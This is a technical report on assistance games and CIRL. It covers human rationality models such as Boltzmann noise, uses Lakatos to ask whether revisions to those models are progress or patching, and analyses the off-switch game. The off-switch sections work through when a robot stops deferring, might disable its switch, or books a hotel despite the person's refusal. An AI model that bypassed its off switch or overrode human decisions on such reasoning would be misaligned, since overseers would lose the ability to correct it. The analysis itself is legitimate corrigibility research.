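# Human rationality assumptions in assistance-game theory: new predictions or patches?

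## What is an assistance game, and what does its model of the person do?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. Both are scored on how well the task turns out for the person, but only the person knows what a good outcome is. The machine, which the literature calls a robot even if it has no body, must work out the goal from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the model under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL. "Assistance game" has since become the broader term, and *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats CIRL as the base case, with one person and one robot.

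Assistance games were proposed because people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, nobody writes the objective down. Only the person knows it, but the robot's payoff still depends on it.

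A robot can observe a person's actions but not their goals, though. To infer the goals, it needs an assumption about how they produce the actions, called the human model. Researchers have replaced this model several times since 2016. They have modelled people as never erring, as erring at random, as teaching the robot, and as having habits that a neural network has learned from recordings. Much of what the theory predicts about a robot's behaviour depends on which model the robot uses.

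### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) supplied early algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also ran into a problem that persists in the field, which is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone does not identify one. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

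*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, rather than choosing one, and updates it with the evidence from each action. The robot in an assistance game does the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to plain IRL as a way to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning, infers their reward function and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself rather than bring it to the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximizing the person's reward. The second objection is deeper. IRL assumes that the robot only observes and that the person simply does the task efficiently, but real instruction includes explaining a step, showing where the spare supplies are, and letting the learner try and fail. Representing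 this kind of teaching requires a model with two active players.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates most of these symbols with an example in which a person and a robot cook together. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but cannot tell the robot which.

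- S is the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state records how much of each ingredient is ready.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the person and to the robot. Each can prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each member, written θ (theta), fixes one thing the person might want; here there are two, sandwich and soup.
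- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, the same number for both players. It is 1 if they complete the meal that θ names and 0 otherwise.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

A random draw from P₀ sets the starting state and the reward parameter θ, which stays fixed during play. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and observe each other's action; the world then moves to a new state according to T. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal pair of policies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the robot learns about θ, so no one has to add teaching or learning as a separate objective.

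The kitchen example has two values of θ, but the definition allows many more. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use a version set in the building game Minecraft, where θ is a house plan and there are about 10^400 possible plans. They also trace the idea to a 2014 "hidden-goal" model by Fern and co-authors. That model treated the person as part of the environment, whereas the 2016 game makes the person a player with reasons to act differently because a robot is watching.

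In the original game, the robot's policy takes past states and past actions as inputs, but not rewards. The person's actions are therefore the robot's only evidence about θ, apart from whatever the starting state reveals, which makes its model of the person important. Other versions of the game relax this restriction. In the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn from results as well as from the person's choices.

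### Why the robot needs to remember only a belief

A robot that had to plan for every possible history of a long interaction would soon run out of computing power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can discard nearly all of the history. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see and gives each player a rule. The person's rule has the form "if you want a sandwich, prepare bread; if you want soup, prepare tomato". This turns the two-player game into a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state is just the world state paired with θ, since θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

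Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each value of θ. Statisticians would call this belief a sufficient statistic. In the kitchen example, the belief is a single number, the probability of soup.

However, the robot cannot get that number from the history. If the person prepares bread, which both meals need, whether this points to a sandwich depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted soup. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) make the general point in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the way the belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, as well as on the action the robot saw. Two robots with the same prior and observations will hold different beliefs if they assume different human models.

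This causes no trouble in the proof, because the coordinator programs both players, so the robot's model of the person is correct by construction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person this way. When a robot works with a real person, its model of that person is a guess.

### The formula that does the learning

All the learning runs through Bayes' rule. After the person takes action a in state s, the robot's new belief is

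P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all values of θ makes the probabilities add up to one. P(θ) is the robot's belief before the action. P(a | s, θ) is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with goal θ would take action a in state s. For a series of actions, the robot applies the rule repeatedly. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the separate probabilities together, which is valid if the person's policy stays fixed over time and does not depend on what has already happened.

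Changing the human model therefore changes only one factor, which statisticians call the likelihood function, and leaves everything else the same. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it as a strength of the Bayesian approach that each model of the expert gives a different likelihood function. This also makes it easy to replace the assumption about the person whenever a result comes out badly.

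### The expert demonstrator and the Boltzmann rule

The oldest choice for the factor is the expert demonstrator, which assumes the person acts optimally on the task as if no robot existed. The Q-value Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward a person with goal θ can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The expert demonstrator always picks an action with the highest Q-value, so any other action has probability zero.

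This assumption combines two claims about people: that they make no mistakes, and that they take no account of the robot. Either can be false while the other is true. For example, a clumsy cook might make mistakes while ignoring the robot, and a skilled cook might hold up the tomato so that the robot will notice it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that taking account of the robot, as the skilled cook does, can produce better results than ignoring it.

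The Boltzmann rule drops the claim about mistakes. It gives every action some probability and favours the better ones:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. A person who follows the rule is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter, and throughout what follows a higher β means a person closer to optimal. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows without limit the person chooses only among the best actions, with equal probability if several tie.

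Papers differ on whether β multiplies or divides the Q-value. Malik and colleagues and Lazarski and Fisac multiply by β, as this report does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divide by it, so their β = 0 is a perfectly rational person. Taking the reciprocal converts one convention into the other, so the β = 2 that Milli and colleagues use in most of their experiments is β = 0.5 in this report.

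Researchers use this rule partly out of habit and convenience. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it one of the simplest departures from full rationality and list uses in research on betting and on attention to advertisements. They also cite a derivation by Ortega and Braun, in which the rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited capacity, set by β, to find out which are good. This gives a rationale for the noise, but it does not show that people choose this way.

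### A worked example

A person stands in front of a coffee and a tea and takes the coffee. The drink the person prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The robot starts with even odds on which one that is. Under the Boltzmann rule a coffee-lover takes coffee with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a tea-lover takes it, by mistake, with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). With an even prior, Bayes' rule gives

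P(prefers coffee | took coffee) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

| β the robot assumes | Chance a coffee-lover takes coffee | Chance a tea-lover takes coffee | Robot's belief in "prefers coffee" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| without limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The person does the same thing in every row, but what the robot learns from it ranges from nothing at β = 0 to everything there is to know as β approaches infinity.

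This difference also changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot fetches the next drink and can also choose water, which is worth 0.8 to anyone. The expected value of coffee equals the probability the robot gives to the person preferring it. A robot that assumes β = 1 brings water, because 0.73 is less than 0.8, while a robot that assumes β = 3 brings coffee.

If the person chooses again on other days, each coffee multiplies the odds on "prefers coffee" by e^β, and each tea divides them by the same amount. At β = 1, four coffees and one tea leave the belief at about 0.95, so an occasional slip does little harm. Under the expert-demonstrator assumption, one coffee rules out the tea-lover and one tea rules out the coffee-lover, so after one of each no hypothesis is left and the formula divides zero by zero. A robot that will watch real people therefore needs some allowance for error, at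 least to keep its beliefs defined.

The robot's certainty in the last row of the table also depends on which hypotheses it started with. Suppose it also considers that the person might like both drinks equally, and gives each of the three hypotheses a prior of one third. A perfectly rational person who is indifferent chooses coffee half the time, so seeing one coffee raises the robot's belief in "prefers coffee" to at most two thirds, however rational it assumes the person is.

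In the Boltzmann rule, only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so doubling that difference has the same effect as doubling β, and a figure such as "β = 1" means little without fixed units of reward. The rule is also sensitive to how the modeller lists the options. If the modeller adds a second, identical cup of coffee and counts it as a separate action, then at β = 1 the belief that the person prefers coffee, after they take one, falls from 0.73 to 0.67, although nothing relevant has changed. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this by treating equivalent actions as one.

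### Human models from 2016 to 2026

- June 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the expert demonstrator beside a person who picks demonstrations for what the robot will learn from them.
- November 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the person control of a robot's off switch, first with flawless judgement and then with Boltzmann noise.
- May 2017: Milli and colleagues model a person who issues orders, some of them mistaken, to a robot that may decline them.
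- June 2018: Malik and colleagues admit any person whose choices depend on Q-values that take the robot's future responses into account.
- July 2018: Cundy and Filan, working on IRL outside the game, model a person who plans hierarchically.
- April 2025: Laidlaw and colleagues train human models on recordings of people building houses in Minecraft, and combine some of them with a planning algorithm.
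- July 2026: Lazarski and Fisac model a person who anticipates how a robot expecting an expert demonstrator will respond, and a robot that expects such a person.

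## What would count as progress rather than patching?

For ten years researchers repeatedly replaced the robot's model of the person while leaving most of the assistance game unchanged. Scientists often have good reason to revise an assumption, but revising one is also the usual way to rescue a failed theory. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell these cases apart in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Alan Musgrave.

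### Hard core and protective belt

To predict where Mars will be tonight, astronomers need both Newton's laws and the masses, positions and speeds of the planets. If Mars turns up in the wrong place, we can conclude only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Astronomers could give up the law of gravitation, or keep it and suppose that an unseen body is pulling Mars off course.

Lakatos concluded that we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a sequence of theories that share a hard core, the claims its researchers have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the hard core and change the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the list of planets.

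On this account, a change to the belt is legitimate, and theoretically progressive, if the new version predicts a fact that the old one did not and that nobody had reason to expect. It is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive when its changes pass both tests, and degenerating when they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) retells one of his examples, Halley's comet. Edmond Halley had data on only part of the comet's path, used Newton's mechanics to calculate the rest, and correctly predicted its return, which no rival theory could have dated.

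Researchers can check for theoretical progress immediately by comparing what the two versions of the theory imply. Confirmation may take decades, so Lakatos required new predictions at every step but confirmed ones only now and then. He also excluded generalizations that can only lead to more facts of the same kind, such as concluding from one white swan that all swans are white. Similarly, proving a theorem for β = 2 would hardly count as progress if someone had already proved it for β = 1.

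People usually call a bad attempt to rescue a theory "ad hoc". Lakatos distinguished three faults under that label. He numbered them, and the names used here are only for convenience.

- An empty rescue predicts nothing new.
- A failed rescue makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. George FitzGerald suggested that bodies shrink slightly as they move, which would explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Critics dismissed the idea as untestable, but Lakatos pointed out that experimenters had tested a version of it and refuted it.
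- A patchwork may predict new facts, even true ones, but no common idea connects one change with the next. Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his day was like this.

Patchwork is a real risk for a field whose human models are borrowed from econometrics, research on teaching and machine learning. Lakatos contrasted patchworks with Newton's way of working. Newton began with one point-sized planet circling a fixed sun, although a fixed sun contradicts his own third law. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and finally let them pull on one another. He made most of these changes before he looked hard at the data, because he could see from the theory itself what was wrong with each model. Lakatos called this kind of plan a positive heuristic, and a research programme that has one is not discredited by starting from a false model.

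Assistance-game researchers also expected to replace their early models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced Boltzmann noise into the off-switch game as a very simple kind of suboptimality, and said that realistic systems would have to allow for human error. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues predicted that more realistic human models would be a fruitful line of research. These plans are less specific than Newton's, since "more realistic" does not specify which change to make next. Teaching is an exception because the game rewards a person for helping the robot to learn, so a theorist could derive the teaching model from the game without any data. Nobody could derive Boltzmann noise that way, so it had to come from outside the game.

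### What makes a fact new

Lakatos first counted a fact as new only if nobody had known or expected it. That standard wrongly excludes the drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory could not account for the drift, and when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory.

In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested repairing Lakatos's account by counting a fact as new for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that the hypothesis was built to solve. Mercury's orbit counts as new for general relativity because Einstein had been working on other problems. John Worrall later put the idea as a rule against using the same fact twice, once to construct a theory and again to support it. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls this the heuristic account of novelty and Lakatos's the temporal account.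 Barnes also lists Musgrave's theoretical account, on which a fact is new if no other theory explains it.

Worrall's rule is clearest when a theory contains an adjustable number, as the Boltzmann rule does. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two equally tiring jobs, one of which pays a dollar more, and takes the better-paid job 73% of the time. A researcher can reproduce that figure by setting β = 1 per dollar. The match is not evidence for the Boltzmann rule, because the researcher chose β to produce it. But once β is fixed, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the person will take the better-paid job 88% of the time when the gap is two dollars and 95% when it is three, provided that each extra dollar is worth the same to them. These predictions could be wrong. For example, if the person took the better-paid job 73% of the time whatever the gap, the Boltzmann rule would be false for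 that person.

Musgrave objected that Zahar's test makes the strength of evidence depend on the scientist's biography. Two scientists could publish the same theory and deserve different credit because they had started from different puzzles. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* shows how hard the biography can be to establish. Historians have variously traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to effervescence, the burning of diamonds, the composition of acids and the weight metals gain when heated, and under Zahar's test each account would exclude a different fact from the evidence.

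Worrall answered that the test is whether the programme gave independent reasons for the hypothesis or whether someone could simply have read it off the results, and that the scientist's private route to it does not matter. Carrier doubts that a strictly logical version of this test can settle much beyond cases involving adjustable numbers and previously unknown facts. On his own criterion, which does not require knowing how the scientist reached the hypothesis, a hypothesis is not ad hoc if it explains at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory gets wrong or does not cover. This version is the easiest to apply to human models, since one sets aside the difficulty that prompted a new model and looks at what else follows from it.

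### No deadline

Promising research programmes can take a long time to produce results. If the Earth circles the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published. The kinetic theory of heat lagged behind its rival for decades before it explained Brownian motion in 1905. Lakatos therefore advised judging young programmes leniently.

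Paul Feyerabend, writing in the same Lakatos and Musgrave volume, replied that the leniency made the standard useless. Without a time limit, it never gives researchers grounds to abandon a programme, since an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. If a limit is set, a researcher who has already waited ten years can ask why not wait eleven. Lakatos defended the standard by saying that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. Musgrave and Charles Pigden, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, regard the problem as still open.

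In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, wrongly judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large gains in IQ scores between generations, which heredity could not explain. Assistance games are only ten years old, so a verdict on them has to be read as a description of their results so far, not as proof that anyone should abandon them.

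### When the results are theorems

Lakatos's account is also hard to apply here because his tests concern predictions that observation can refute, whereas most results about assistance games are theorems, and no experiment can refute a correct proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that the debate over whether predicted facts count for more than facts already known has recently extended to logic. But before he wrote about physics, Lakatos had written about mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963–64.

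The dialogue follows a conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 (V − E + F = 2). The characters have Cauchy's proof of the conjecture, and then start to find exceptions.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
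| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

One way to save the conjecture is to declare that the hollow cube and the picture frame are not real polyhedra. Lakatos called this monster-barring, and we learn nothing about solids from it.

It is better to find the step in the proof that fails. Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which can't be done with a picture frame. The mathematician can add to the theorem the hidden condition that the surface must stretch flat in this way. The theorem is then true but covers fewer solids. The restriction can be too severe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. A ban on all solids with holes would exclude the drilled cube, for which the formula holds.

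The best response is a more general theorem that also covers the exceptions. Mathematicians eventually found one: V − E + F = 2s − 2t + r, where s is the number of separate surfaces, t the number of tunnels and r the number of holes cut in individual faces. The hollow cube has two surfaces, which gives 4. The picture frame has one surface and one tunnel, which gives 0. The drilled cube has one surface, one tunnel and two faces with a hole in them, which gives 2. The formula also gives an answer for solids that nobody had considered when the argument began.

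Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot unsure of its goal benefits from leaving a rational person in control of its off switch. They also raised an awkward case for the theorem, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Limiting the theorem to rational people would be a patch, because it would exclude the toddler. A formula for how much human error a robot should tolerate, given how unsure it is of its goal, would be progress, because it would cover toddlers, competent adults and everyone in between.

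Lakatos also judged that Rudolf Carnap's formal programme in inductive logic was degenerating, although it made no empirical predictions that could fail. Carnap had set out to explain how evidence supports scientific theories. Each attempt raised technical problems, the solutions raised more, and the programme ended up with papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that a programme's problem could change, but he objected to exchanging an interesting problem for duller ones of the programme's own making. Assistance games began with the problem of helping people whose goals a machine has to infer. If researchers proved ever finer results about Boltzmann-rational agents without finding out whether those agents resemble people, the field would have drifted in the same way.

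### Three kinds of prediction

When researchers change the human model, they may be making any of three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of prediction | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | If a person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, a robot that is sure enough of the goal will stop deferring to them | A proof or a calculation |
| Behavioural | People choose more revealing actions when a robot is trying to learn from them | An experiment with people |
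| Performance | A robot that expects to be taught helps real cooks better than one that does not | A trial of both robots with the same kinds of people |

A new formal prediction can make a change theoretically progressive but not empirically progressive, because a proof shows only what follows if people behave as the model assumes.

A robot can perform well with a false model of the person. In the example of the two drinks, a robot that has seen the person take one coffee will bring coffee rather than water if it assumes any β above about 1.4. So if the person's true β is 1.5, a robot that assumes 3 will be overconfident but will bring the same drink as a robot that assumes the correct value. An accurate model can be useless in practice, for instance if the robot cannot compute with it fast enough.

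Fisac and colleagues reported that a robot in a simulated kitchen completed meals far more often if it expected to be taught. No people took part, and the simulated cooks chose their actions by the rule that the robot assumed. The success rates are therefore formal predictions derived from the model, not evidence of how well the robot would perform with people. The team did draw on findings about how people teach one another, but by Worrall's rule those findings cannot count again in the model's favour, because they were used to build it. The model's claim that people treat robots as they treat human learners still has to be tested.

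### Is the person's rationality part of the core?

The assumption about the person's rationality looks like part of what Lakatos called the protective belt, because researchers kept changing it. But he thought that a claim belongs to the core when researchers have decided to keep it, and that a core forms slowly, by trial and error. The researchers who built assistance games have described this assumption in different ways.

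Stuart Russell, a co-author of the first papers on assistance games, gives three principles for safe machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what they are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. None of these principles mentions rationality, so if they form the core, researchers may replace the human model with any other they like. But behaviour carries information about preferences only if the two are connected, and the principles don't specify how.

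Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, called it "a key assumption" of the off-switch game that the person acts, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function. They argued that the robot has reason to defer because it is uncertain about what the person wants and assumes the person is good at acting on those wants. On this view, approximate rationality is part of the theory's core, and only the degree of approximation can change.

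Fisac and colleagues relaxed the rationality assumption less than their claim to "depart from the ideal assumption of a rational human agent" suggests. Their simulated person still follows the Boltzmann rule. In one respect, this person has a harder task than the expert demonstrator, because they must also estimate what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues treat errors in that estimate as part of the noise.

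Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that rational-choice models, including noisy ones, describe people badly, and that preferences do not capture everything people value. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those for a good assistant, instead of with one person's preferences.

"Rationality" covers several assumptions here, not all of which belong to the core of the theory. The assumption that the person has a reward function that stays fixed during the game does belong to the core, because it is part of the game's definition. A researcher who dropped it would be studying a different model.

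Another assumption is that the person's actions depend on that reward function in some way the robot can use. The robot needs this too, since at β = 0 it learns nothing. But the person need not choose well, since someone who reliably took the drink they liked less would be just as informative to a robot that knew about the habit. In the off-switch game, the person does have to choose well, because the robot lets their decision stand.

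The rule that links reward to action is an auxiliary hypothesis, and the tests of novelty apply to it. Researchers have exchanged the expert demonstrator, the Boltzmann rule and the teaching model for one another without giving up the assistance game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the fixed reward function itself, so neither a better value of β nor a human model trained on more data would answer their objection.

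## Does the off-switch result survive a person who makes mistakes?

The off-switch game is the simplest setting for seeing how an assumption about human error changes a robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it around an old worry that a capable machine may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

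### Act, switch off, or ask

A robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room for someone. The action is worth U to that person, who knows U. The robot has only a belief about it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's belief;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
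- propose the action and wait, while the person either lets it proceed or presses the switch.

Let π(U) be the chance that the person lets an action worth U proceed. Waiting then yields U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[π(U)U]. The deference incentive is this value minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot gains by waiting when Δ is positive. Only the function π in the formula, which models the human, depends on what we assume about the person.

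Suppose first that the person presses the switch at random, so that π(U) is the same number p for every U. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so the robot can always do at least as well by either switching itself off, which is worth 0, or acting immediately, which is worth E[U]. Waiting can be better than both only if the person's decision depends on U.

### A person who never errs

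A rational person lets the action proceed when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Therefore Δ is never negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best choice.

If an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A rational person would block the harmful version, so waiting is worth 0.8. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 0.4, which equals the expected harm the person prevents. The argument still works if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, although the gain is then small.

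The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, disappears if the robot is certain of U. Then Δ = π(U)U − max(U, 0), which equals −(1 − π(U))U when U is positive and π(U)U when U is negative. Neither expression can exceed 0, and each equals 0 only if the person is sure to choose correctly. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swap the two cases, but their conclusion is right.) So a robot that is certain of U is indifferent about deferring to a perfectly rational person and prefers not to defer to anyone else.

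*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that this indifference disappears if communicating reduces the payoff at all. A robot without uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational person. The paper also modifies the game so that the robot first learns from the person's choices between pairs of options, some of them mistaken. In 1,000 simulations with 30 choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's values, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three robots that kept track of their uncertainty all deferred in some cases, and differed little. The simulated people made the kind of errors the robots' models assumed, so the experiment checks the theorem in a more realistic learning problem but does not test how people behave.

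### Adding noise

To cover cases like the toddler in the driverless car, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. With two options, worth U and 0, the Boltzmann rule becomes

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

For the action worth +1 or −2, the results are as follows.

| β | Chance that a good action proceeds | Chance that a harmful action proceeds | Value of waiting | Δ |
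|---|---|---|---|---|
| without limit | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The robot stops deferring when β falls below about 0.53. A person at that level makes the wrong decision roughly 35% of the time, so the robot tolerates a good deal of error. It tolerates much less when it is more confident that the action is good. At a 95% chance that it is good, the boundary rises to about β = 2.2, where the person wrongly blocks only one good action in ten.

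In general, as in these figures, a higher β makes deferring more valuable under the Boltzmann rule. At β = 0, Δ is −|E[U]|/2, and as β grows it rises towards the positive value for a rational person. So unless E[U] is 0, any robot that is unsure whether the action is good or bad has exactly one boundary, above which it gains by deferring. A short calculation shows that this boundary is always greater than 2|E[U]| / E[U²]. In the example, that lower bound is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, just below the true boundary.

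### What the boundary depends on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an exact formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, meaning a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction is any decision by the person that overrides the robot's best guess. This means pressing the switch when μ is positive, because the robot would have acted, or letting the action proceed when μ is negative, because the robot would have switched itself off.

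The second term, |μ| Pr(correction), is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random. It grows with the robot's confidence in its guess and with the chance of a correction.

The first term is the benefit of asking someone who knows something about U. The slope of π, written π′(U), is how much the chance of approval rises when the action becomes slightly better. The robot averages this slope over its belief and multiplies it by σ², its uncertainty. A very uncertain robot therefore gains a lot even from a person who responds only weakly to U. If the average slope is negative, meaning the person tends to be more likely to approve worse actions, the robot never gains by deferring.

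The proof uses a standard identity for normally distributed U, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max(μ, 0) turns the first term on the right into −|μ| Pr(correction). For a Boltzmann-rational person, the slope π′(U) is β π(U)(1 − π(U)). It is small when β is low, because the person hardly responds to U, and when the person's answer is almost certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers and can choose how uncertain it will be. The customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one doesn't know which action to propose. Adding more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, as the formula predicts, but it left the customers worse off, and their loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose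 from.

They also acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had another source of information, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### Other patterns of error

The boundary does not depend on bell curves or Boltzmann noise. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They treated a person who sometimes errs as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite goals, which let them use standard game theory. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

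Their result amounts to a comparison of two costs. A robot that would otherwise act should ask first if the harm it expects the person to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects the person to block by mistake. In the example at β = 1, the person prevents 0.35 of expected harm and blocks 0.22 of expected benefit, and the difference is the Δ of 0.14 in the table, apart from rounding. (Misprints in the theorem and its corollary obscure this, but the last line of the theorem's proof is correct.)

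A robot that would act by default therefore loses by consulting someone who blocks too much, but it loses nothing by consulting someone who approves too much, because at worst that person approves what the robot would have done anyway.

The five numbers are not quite as general as Wängberg and colleagues claim. Their formula multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value of a good action, which is valid only if the person is equally reliable about slightly good and very good actions. Under the Boltzmann rule, the person is more reliable about very good ones. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 10, and β = 1. The person nearly always approves the action worth 10, so the expected value of waiting, given that the action is good, is about 5.0, but the five-number formula gives about 3.9.

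Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who tries to minimise their own utility is an unnatural model of human error. With only two options, this objection is mainly about how the error is described, since the wrong option is also the worst one. It would matter with three options, because people who make mistakes do not usually pick the worst one.

The kind of mistakes a person makes can matter more than how often she makes them. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers Rob, a robot that can book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice first is worth 40.5. If Alice is equally likely to answer wrongly whatever the hotel is worth to her, Rob stops asking once the probability of a wrong answer exceeds about 1.2%. But if she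 makes Boltzmann errors, which happen mostly when she is nearly indifferent to the hotel, then by the same calculation Rob keeps asking until she is wrong about 8% of the time.

Neth also uses the example to separate deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a well-known result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. However, a robot that defers has to accept the answer as well as hear it. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer, but he would book the room even if she said no. After a refusal, he assigns a probability of about 84% to her not wanting the hotel, but booking still looks worthwhile because the gain if she likes it is much larger than the loss if she doesn't.

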